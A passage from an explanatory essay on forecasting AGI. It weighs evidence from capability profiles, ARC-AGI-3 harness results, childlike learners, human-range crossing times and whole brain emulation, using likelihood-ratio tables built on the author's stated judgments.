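| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. If that pace continued, it would reach 100 around the start of 2029. But only some abilities improved, and both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. Tests of that ability include remembering a person met yesterday and applying a new formatting rule learned earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability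 alongside the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores instead of adding them, would give both models zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how developers work around such gaps. A model that can't store memories can reread a huge amount of text at the start of every task, which looks like memory until a task lasts for weeks. They think that people who mistake these workarounds for truly broad ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

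The scores are old by the standards of the field, and in August 2026 the definition's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also come from human tests, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of checking these tests on people can't show that an adapted test measures the same ability in an AI system. People who do well on a vocabulary test usually reason well too, but a language model might do well on one without reasoning well.

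ARC-AGI-3 is meant to avoid that problem by testing how a system learns, so that stored knowledge is little help. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when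 a game gets long.

The gap between the scores therefore comes mostly from memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did far better once it could keep its reasoning.

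The right score depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is fair for comparing Astra with other models, and it gives 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixed the two harnesses. Using the adapter is reasonable for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game doesn't forget what they were thinking after every move. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a tougher standard than an ordinary adult's performance.

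ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it doesn't claim Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most jobs. The result is good evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar, self-contained system as quickly as a person. It doesn't show whether Astra could learn from months of experience, which is closer to the ability GPT-5 scored zero on.

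### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some academics think that the evidence is already sufficient. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, answer their own question with a yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". (One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, is a different person from the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test.)

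The *Nature* article assumes that humans have general intelligence and asks no more of a machine than people ask of each other. According to a summary by Johnson of UC San Diego, it rejects a single decisive test and looks for evidence at three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which general intelligence can't require because very few humans achieve it. The article says that the best language models have reached the first two levels, citing GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test, gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with proving new theorems.

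Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He says people most often use "AGI" for a system more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and that AI isn't there yet. He thinks the human level matters because an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce.

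The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus co-authored the ten-ability definition of AGI, on which GPT-5 scored 57. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester complains that he has since moved the debate to ten requirements taken from a bet, and says several of them look more like superintelligence. Forrester says AGI has arrived by the criteria it wrote down in August 2025, but considers it barely competent.

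These people mostly agree about what AI systems can do, but disagree about whether test results show general ability in a machine, as they usually do in a person. Chen and colleagues rightly point out that nobody demands perfection or universal expertise from a human before calling them intelligent. But an employer can assume that a person with an olympiad medal can also remember last week's meeting. The employer would have to check this with an AI system, and on the published profile GPT-5 would have failed. Todd's usage is more helpful for forecasting because it leaves open a question that matters to people's plans. Anyone who accepts the *Nature* commentary's definition should put the probability of AGI at 100% today, and then ask separately when AI will be able to do most people's work.

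### Doing whatever an adult can do at a keyboard

Office workers learn a new employer's systems over several weeks, remember who asked for what, notice when an instruction makes no sense, and finish work that nobody has described precisely. A chatbot that could do all of this as well as an ordinary adult, in any job that people do on a computer, would be close to AGI on every definition in use. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) argues that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI, and he suggests a "Turing-AGI Test" of whether a system can do a job.

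A chatbot that matched an adult would leave almost nothing to forecast for someone who defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult's mind. It could still fall short of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard of 90th-percentile professionals, which an ordinary adult can't meet. AI could conceivably reach the level of an average employee and stay there for years.

AGI would probably follow soon after a chatbot that matches an adult. A system that learns as well as an adult could study law, accounting and programming at the same time, and its developers could copy whatever it learned. It could also do much of the routine work in AI research. Current models are well above the ordinary adult in mathematics and general knowledge, so a system that also matched adults at what they do best would probably surpass them in many fields as soon as it appeared. The wait would be longer if AGI is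 defined to include physical work.

### How far each version should move a forecast

The table below gives rough likelihood ratios for AGI by 2039, using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and its experts' implied starting probability of 20%. All the chances are judgments. They are for each event happening by the end of 2029, except for the ARC-AGI-3 result, which has already happened.

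| Event | Chance if AGI comes by 2039 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another chatbot passes a five-minute Turing test | 99% | 98% | about 1 | 20% |
| A computer passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, as it looked in spring 2026 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A system matches adults on all ten abilities | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
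| A system does whatever an adult can do at a keyboard | 30% | 1.5% | 20 | 83% |

Passing a five-minute Turing test was once a much more informative milestone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes was confident that no machine could talk and act as adult humans do. A convincing chatbot would have astonished anyone who agreed with him. But LLaMa-3.1-405B has passed the test and is clearly not close to replacing professionals, so the test is easy to pass even if AGI is still far away. The experts' 20% estimate also already accounts for the first results from San Diego.

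The two-hour test deserves a little more weight. The models have already held up for 15 minutes, so a pass by 2029 is quite likely whether or not AGI is near. In either case, somebody has to organise the contest. A failure after several serious attempts would be more informative than a success. The ratio for such a failure is 0.3 to 0.5, which would lower the forecast to 13%.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is newer than the survey, so it may justify an update. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even when they solved the games. A forecaster who expected the same should raise their forecast. The ratio is still modest because a company's systems can improve at self-contained puzzles without improving much at messy work, and Naam's figures on research tasks suggest this gap is large. Someone who thinks that learning new rules quickly was the main missing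 ability could defend a ratio of 3, which would raise the forecast to 43%.

Adult scores on all ten abilities would be a different kind of evidence, because they would mean that no ability still scored zero and, most importantly, that the system could store what it learned. In most scenarios without AGI by 2039, some such gap remains. The ratio isn't larger than 5 because the tests might not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person, and because Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

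The ratio of 20 for keyboard work depends on the argument that AI is unlikely to stay at the ordinary adult's level for a decade. Someone who finds that argument weak might give the event a 5% chance in worlds without AGI by 2039. The ratio would then be 6 and the forecast 60%.

A forecaster shouldn't multiply these ratios together, because a system that could do any keyboard job would almost certainly match adults on the ten abilities too.

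News of an event is also weaker evidence than the event. Suppose that if no system can do an adult's keyboard work by the end of 2029, there is a 10% chance that a company persuades people otherwise with a good demonstration, regardless of when AGI comes. The chance of hearing that a system can do this work is then 37% if AGI comes by 2039 and about 11% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to a little over 3, and the forecast rises to 45% instead of 83%.

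### What the word "app" adds

For someone who defines AGI only by ability, learning that an adult-level system is also an app should hardly change the forecast. An app is cheap and almost anyone can use it, but that is little evidence of what the underlying system can do. A company might sell a mediocre chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, or keep a far better one for its own researchers.

Newman and the Forecasting Research Institute both include price in the milestone, and the Institute's definition also requires the system to be on sale. A laboratory demonstration can fall far short of those conditions. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run with the Standard harness, while it paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. An adult-level app would already have met the conditions on price and availability, leaving only those on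 ability.

Wide access also lets outsiders check the claim. If thousands of people can try the system on their own work, they will soon expose a misleading demonstration. In the example above, cutting the chance of a successful false claim from 10% to 2% raises the likelihood ratio from about 3 to about 9, and the forecast from 45% to 69%. An app affects a forecast about ability mainly by allowing this checking.

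The lack of an app is weak evidence against near-term AGI, because companies decide when to release what they have. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations could use the model before ordinary subscribers could. A company with a system that could do any office job might have stronger reasons to wait, including safety and the advantage of keeping the system for its own research.

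## A system with only a child's abilities

A system with a six-year-old's abilities would be a weaker sign of AGI than any of the adult-level chatbots if it only matched a child's scores. But a six-year-old can also learn, and fifteen or twenty years of ordinary teaching and experience will turn her into an adult. A system could perform like a child without learning like one. A system that did learn like a child would pick up about as much as a child does from about as much experience, and would keep doing so year after year.

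A system that learns as a child does could be stronger evidence of near-term AGI than a chatbot with adult scores. The chatbot's scores show what its training has achieved so far, but more of that training may add little. The childlike system would score badly at first, but it would learn in the same way as every professional who grew up to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile standard. Its developers would already have a process that leads to adult ability, and would mostly have to wait for it to finish.

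That record comes from human children, though, whose brains keep maturing into their twenties, partly under genetic control. A machine might match a child's progress for a few years and then stop improving.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed building a childlike learner in the same paper that introduced his imitation game. He wanted a faster method than writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if they never threw any work away.

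Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers might write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Evolution works in a similar way, but an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can fix it without waiting for a lucky mutation.

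Turing had already tried teaching a simple machine with rewards and punishments, though he didn't consider the experiment a real success. He also saw that these signals alone would teach too slowly, because each "yes" or "no" gives the pupil at most one bit of information, so the teacher needs a language as well. Companies now train chatbots with a similar mixture, first using more text than any child could read and then rewarding good answers.

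The doubtful part of Turing's plan is the assumption that a child's mind is like a mostly blank notebook. AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in a written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and he thinks people have found few of them. If he is right, a childlike learner will be very hard to build, and whoever builds one will have solved most of what still separates AI from people. If Turing was right, such a learner could come from a fairly short program and some quick experiments. A working example would be important news in either case, because the remaining step would be to educate it.

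### How long the step to adulthood might take

Nobody has measured how long a machine takes to go from a child's abilities to an adult's. People have long argued about a related question, the size of the gap between the least and most able adults.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the distance in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny, although people picture them at opposite ends of the scale. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ far less in design from each other than either does from a chimpanzee. Some people go further and conclude that once AI reaches the bottom of the human range, it will soon pass the top.

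AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, checked this by measuring how long AI had taken to cross the human range at particular tasks.

| Task | From first attempt to human beginner | From human beginner to the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | up to 19 years | more than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years |
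| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | more than 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

If going from beginner to expert level were a small step for engineers, AI should have taken a long time to reach the beginner's level and then quickly passed the experts. Image classification roughly followed that pattern, but the three games did the opposite. Chess programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took half a century to pass the best players.

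The dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its 1957 starting point from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Its end point is 2006, when the program Rybka passed the highest human rating, although Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely played in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) sets its end point at only a high professional level.

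The quick result for photographs is also somewhat doubtful. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the beginner's level on five people, whose median accuracy was 81%, and the expert's level on one trained annotator, who got about 95% right. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so the top of the human range may be higher. But board games may also be unusual, because people have spent centuries extending the range of skill in them.

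In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander called the evidence for slow crossings of the human range very convincing and tried to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's argument. One possible explanation is that people share a design but differ greatly in ability because of small faults caused by harmful mutations. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. If human differences arise this way, the width of the human range would reveal little about how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he was wrong about how long AI would take to cross that range.

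However, these measurements are a poor guide to a childlike learner, which could improve without people supplying each improvement. In chess, the crossing took 49 years because programmers had to keep rewriting the programs and waiting for faster computers. Kasparov went from beginner to world champion by the age of 22, using the same brain throughout. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess in 2017, went from random moves to a superhuman level in less than a day.

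Educating a child-level system could still take too long for some forecasts. Suppose a machine that learns like a six-year-old appears at the end of 2029. At a human pace, it would reach the level of an 18-year-old at the end of 2041, too late for a forecast of AGI by 2039. Six-year-olds are awake for about 14 hours a day, so a machine that learned at their waking pace around the clock would reach that level in seven years, by the end of 2036. To match an excellent 35-year-old professional by the end of 2039, it would have to fit 29 years of learning into ten, about three times the human pace when sleep is included.

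Teaching a child-level system seems easy for reading and mathematics, and much harder for anything that depends on talking to people or handling objects. Developers could save time by teaching different professions to different copies, but they would still have to find a way to combine the copies into the single system that some definitions of AGI require.

### What AI researchers expected in 2009

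Specialists surveyed by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) for *How long until human-level AI?* didn't agree on the commonly assumed order in which AI matches a child, then an adult, then a genius. The survey covered 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI held in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 were actively doing AI research. They were asked when AI would solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), pass a Turing test, do Nobel-quality science and become superhuman.

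The median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Participants did not clearly consider third-grade ability easier to reach. In an April 2010 post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blogger read from the published chart that 42% expected AI to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years and 38% expected third-grade ability in the same period, or nine and eight people in a group of 21. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, destinyland counted seven who expected Nobel-level work within twenty years.

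The participants agreed only that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other milestones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the results, gives some of their reasons for ordering the rest differently. One participant thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that imitates a person has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought the third-grade milestone might come first, because better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child."

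The second prediction has held up well. Language models pass school exams far above third grade and still lack things that every third-grader has. The median forecasts look less accurate, at least for conversation, since GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test about fifteen years before 2040. But when participants asked which test to think of, the survey's organisers told them a one-hour test, which is longer than any the San Diego researchers ran. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably more optimistic than other experts.

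### Skills in a different order from a child's

Benson-Tilsen's opponent in the debate on short timelines grades OpenAI's models by the school level of their writing. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in June 2018, GPT-2 like a middle-school pupil in 2019, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023. He puts Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024, at graduate level. If the grades are roughly right, AI progressed through most of the levels of written schoolwork in under six years, much faster than it progressed through the range of human skill at chess.

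Each model was a new system, with more computing power and more text than the last, so no single learner advanced from one school year to the next. Benson-Tilsen objects that the models improved by learning from human writing and could stall near the level of the people who wrote it. His opponent accepts that this rules out a simple extrapolation, but expects training with rewards to lift the limit, because a model can then learn from its own successful answers.

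The grades also don't show what the models couldn't do. GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics section of the SAT but still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. Children can see, grasp objects and recognise familiar people long before they can read. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks for reading and mathematics in its ten-ability profile but zero for storing long-term memories, although even a four-year-old can usually remember a person they met the day before.

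Physical understanding seems to have lagged for a related reason. Children learn much of it by watching things fall, roll and break. Bouchard writes in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (2025) that AI models couldn't yet learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, despite years of work.

GPT-5 therefore had no mental age. The average of its scores would not describe any real child. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a similar problem with putting narrow AI on a single scale of intelligence. Such a system ranks below people because it can do only a few things, even if it does them better than anyone. A forecaster waiting for "a child-level AI" should write down which abilities count. Otherwise, a company will be able to claim the milestone with a model that passes a third-grade exam but can't remember anything from the day before.

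### Learning from little, and learning on the job

A childlike learner would have to learn a lot from little experience. Benson-Tilsen argues that children form most of their concepts themselves. A toddler works out what a chair is largely independently and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model picks up the concept from what people have written. Both sides of the debate agree that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing, but they disagree about whether this is a basic flaw.

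His opponent changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. By his account, entrants who adjusted the design and trained on the same text more times reached the level of GPT-2, which he rates as equal to a middle-school pupil's writing. He adds that larger models generally learn more from each example, so model size may explain some of the remaining gap.

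This is evidence that language models' need for huge amounts of data can be reduced, but GPT-2 was a weak model by today's standards. Writing plausible sentences is also a small part of what a child learns in the same years. BabyLM's winning models would be much closer to childlike learners if they kept improving at the same rate when trained on as much language as a teenager has encountered, and then as much as an adult has.

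Bouchard takes the opposite view, that slow learning is the main reason AGI is far away. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar copied human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard compares this with a hypothetical person who plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which amounts to about 23 years of practice. By this comparison, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

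The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaStar. A human player already has years of experience seeing, planning and playing other games, none of which is counted as practice here. DeepMind also had little reason to limit the number of training games, since a computer could easily play them against itself. Accounting for both would shrink the ratio, though probably not to anywhere near 1.

AlphaStar's performance after training is more relevant to work. Unlike its opponents, it was no longer learning. Some leading players suspect that it stopped climbing because the top league is small, so the same opponents kept meeting it and found its weaknesses.

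Chatbots usually have the same limitation. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the developer normally freezes them before release. Because the weights stay the same, the model can use a correction only while it is in the text the model is reading. To preserve a correction, developers can have the model save notes and reread them later, or they can train a new version. An office worker who is told once that a certain client hates phone calls can remember it without notes or retraining, and after a few months she also has a feel for the job that she couldn't put into notes.

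Sceptics treat the inability to learn from a few examples as the main gap because it would prevent a model from making up for its other gaps. Nearly every job keeps changing, and many involve knowledge that nobody has recorded. Bouchard mentions psychotherapy sessions, which privacy keeps out of training data, and factory tools too obscure to appear in any video. A person can learn such work from a few examples, but there will never be enough for a system that needs thousands of times more.

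Later evidence has weakened parts of the argument. Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but the 2026 commentary in *Nature* cites language models' help with proving new theorems. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a bigger problem for the claim about speed. Before it played those games, Astra had been trained on far more text than any person could read, but people also bring a lifetime of experience to a new game.

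Bouchard's case now depends mostly on whether a system can keep what it learns. No published result shows a system becoming steadily better at a job over several months, as a new employee does. A system that did so would have the most important part of childlike learning, even if it resembled a child in no other way.

### Two updates

Like those for chatbots, the calculations below start from a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The last two events have to happen by the end of 2029, and the chances are again judgments.

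| Event | Chance if AGI comes by 2039 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot passes a third-grade exam | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| One system, with fixed training, matches an eight-year-old in language, arithmetic, vision and physical reasoning | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A system learns like a child for two years, across many subjects | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |

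The third-grade exam doesn't change the forecast because the result is already known. The broader child-level system would have some abilities that current systems lack, but most forecasters should expect one by 2029 whether or not they expect near-term AGI. Its absence by then would be more informative. The chance of that is 10% if near-term AGI is coming and 25% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.4, which lowers the forecast to 9%.

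If AGI is coming by 2039, the chance of a childlike learner being built by 2029 is only 20%, because developers might reach AGI by another route or build the learner later. The chance falls to 2% if AGI is not coming by 2039, because something would have to stop the learner from developing into AGI in the following ten years. It might stop improving at the level of a ten-year-old, cost too much to teach or run into a government ban. Someone who takes those obstacles more seriously could raise the 2% to 5%, which would lower the ratio of the two chances to 4 and the forecast to 50%.

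A forecaster can check the 71% by estimating what would follow the event. Suppose the learner has a 75% chance of eventually reaching the professional standard, and a 90% chance of doing so by 2039 if it ever does. Together, these give it about a 68% chance of reaching the standard by 2039. If the learner fails or is too slow, other research might still have its original 20% chance, which adds about 6 points. The total of 74% is close enough to 71% to suggest that the judgments are consistent, though all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

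On these numbers, the childlike learner is stronger evidence for near-term AGI than a chatbot that matches adults on all ten abilities, which raised the forecast to 56%. It is weaker evidence than a system that can already do whatever an adult does at a keyboard, which raised the forecast to 83%, because the childlike learner would still have to develop adult abilities. If no childlike learner appears by the end of 2029, the forecast would fall only to 17%, since one was unlikely to appear that soon.

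The update should be proportionally larger for someone like Bouchard, who puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000. If slow learning is the main obstacle, a childlike learner would almost certainly come first in any world where AGI arrives by then. Bouchard might give such a system a 90% chance of appearing in those worlds and a 1% chance in the rest, a ratio of 90. Starting from exactly 1 in 5,000, the forecast would rise to about 1.8%, which is still low but roughly 90 times higher than before.

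A childlike learner would also be easy to fake or misjudge. A chatbot trained on the internet can imitate a six-year-old and appear to learn. If there is a 10% chance of a convincing false claim by 2029 when no real learner exists, news of a childlike learner has a ratio of only about 2.4 and raises the forecast to 37%. Outsiders could test the claim by choosing a subject the system has never encountered, counting the examples it gets and checking again a year later. If that cut the chance of a false claim to 1%, the same news would raise the forecast to 64%.

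## A whole human brain simulated on one GPU

"A whole human brain simulated on one GPU" could describe a demonstration that was nearly possible twenty years ago, or an event that would almost settle whether AGI is near. In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses (the connections between neurons), roughly the numbers in a human brain. He used 27 ordinary processors, which took 50 days to compute one second of activity. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) explains that this was possible because his program saved a huge amount of memory by regenerating the synapses whenever it needed them instead of storing them. But a network with made-up connections can't contain anything that a real brain has learned.

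Researchers can also build a simulation from a connectome, a map of how the neurons in a real brain are connected. Such a model has realistic wiring, but it may do nothing that looks like thinking. An emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at a chosen level of detail, so it should think and act as the original would.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent a memory if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

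### How much detail an emulation needs

A model of the brain could represent whole regions, individual neurons or single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, and the table shows five of them with their rough estimates of what it would take to run a human brain at normal speed. The last column divides the memory estimate by the 288 gigabytes on one Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre GPU.

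| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory | Operations per second | GPUs needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Connections between about 100,000 brain regions | 30 megabytes | unknown | 1 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10^15 | about 170 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse | 8,000 terabytes | 10^18 | about 28,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 terabytes | 10^22 | about 35,000 |
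| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 1 million terabytes | 10^25 | about 3.5 million |

More detailed brain models need more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. Nobody knows what each brain region computes, as a region-by-region model would require, but a neuron-by-neuron model would need only good rules for how a neuron responds to its neighbours. The main attraction of emulation as a route to human-level AI is that if the parts and connections were right, thinking should follow even if nobody could explain it.

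The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop mattering. Engineers can predict what a computer will do from its bits, without tracking the electric currents underneath. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies can change the whole flow. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, though two suspected that early attempts might have to include the states of proteins.

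Zanichelli and colleagues still treat this as an open question, and the answer affects how much hardware a simulation needs. By the 2008 estimates, going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the required memory by 125 and the required computing power by ten million.

### Scanning, modelling and checking

The thinnest branches of a neuron can be 50 nanometres wide or less, so the workshop agreed that a scan would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Researchers can scan a brain at this resolution only if it is dead. They preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

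The largest piece of human brain yet scanned with electron microscopy is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, of which people had fully checked only 104 in the first release. Scanning an entire human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression could shrink the images by a factor of up to 128.

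Mapping even a mouse brain would be a very large project. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. The second figure may already be out of date, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 system that reportedly makes this correction 84 times faster. If that speedup held for a whole mouse brain, the correction would cost about $80–250 million.

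A finished map would still leave out much of what a modeller needs. Electron microscopes show where synapses are, but very little about the chemistry that determines how they act. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Simulations can now reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but researchers still lack much of the data for a faithful emulation. Modellers often fill such gaps by adjusting the unknown numbers until the output looks like recordings from a living animal. Many different settings can give the same output, so a good match doesn't prove that the model works the way the animal's nervous system does.

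Better checks are possible. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning its brain, then testing whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. For a human emulation, they describe a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the person try to tell the emulation from the original. Experimenters can also switch off the same neurons in the model and in living animals and compare the effects.

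All of this requires recordings, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain at this resolution may never be possible. If so, a human emulation would depend on rules researchers had worked out in smaller animals.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the newer report's findings, instead identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. This makes it less likely that faster chips alone will produce an emulation.

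### What researchers have simulated

The models in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of the field.

| Model | Size | Source of the wiring | Hardware and speed | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain (2024) | More than 127,400 neurons, over 50 million synapses | Real connectome | Models of this size fit on one GPU | Responses in the feeding and grooming circuits |
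| Mouse visual cortex (2020) | 52,000 detailed neurons, 179,000 simple ones | Estimated from experiments | – | Responses to moving stripes |
| Part of rat cortex (2024) | 4.2 million neurons, 14.2 billion synapses | Inferred from the shapes of neurons | Supercomputer | Responses to simulated whisker movements |
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | Statistical rules | 82,944 supercomputer nodes, 578 times slower than life | Firing rates during a reflex eye movement |
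| Whole human brain (2023) | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | Estimated from brain scans | 14,012 GPUs, 65–119 times slower than life | Brain-scan signals and ratings of pictures |

The fly brain is the smallest in the table, but its model has the most realistic wiring. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built the model from a connectome of an adult fruit fly. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the connectome, and used predictions about each neuron's chemistry to decide whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

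That left one number to adjust, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond and what silencing some of them would do. Its predictions were correct in 91% of 164 comparisons with experiments.

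This is impressive for a model with so little tuning, and it suggests that wiring explains a good deal of what a brain does. But the predictions mainly concerned two circuits that biologists already knew well, and the model had no body, so it couldn't actually eat or groom. Other teams have made virtual flies that walk and fly, though conventional artificial neural networks mostly control them.

Modellers of rodent brains have had to estimate the wiring. The Blue Brain Project placed rat neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close, and then removed connections until the totals looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result is realistic only statistically. The Allen Institute tuned its model of mouse visual cortex to recordings from living mice. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions, but researchers later found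 that the model's electrical currents didn't match real ones and had to adjust its connections.

Neither model covers a whole brain, which in a mouse has about 70 million neurons. A model can also predict neural activity well without copying the brain. In 2025, another team trained an ordinary deep neural network on recordings from mice watching films, without any wiring map, and it could predict how the mice's neurons would respond to new films.

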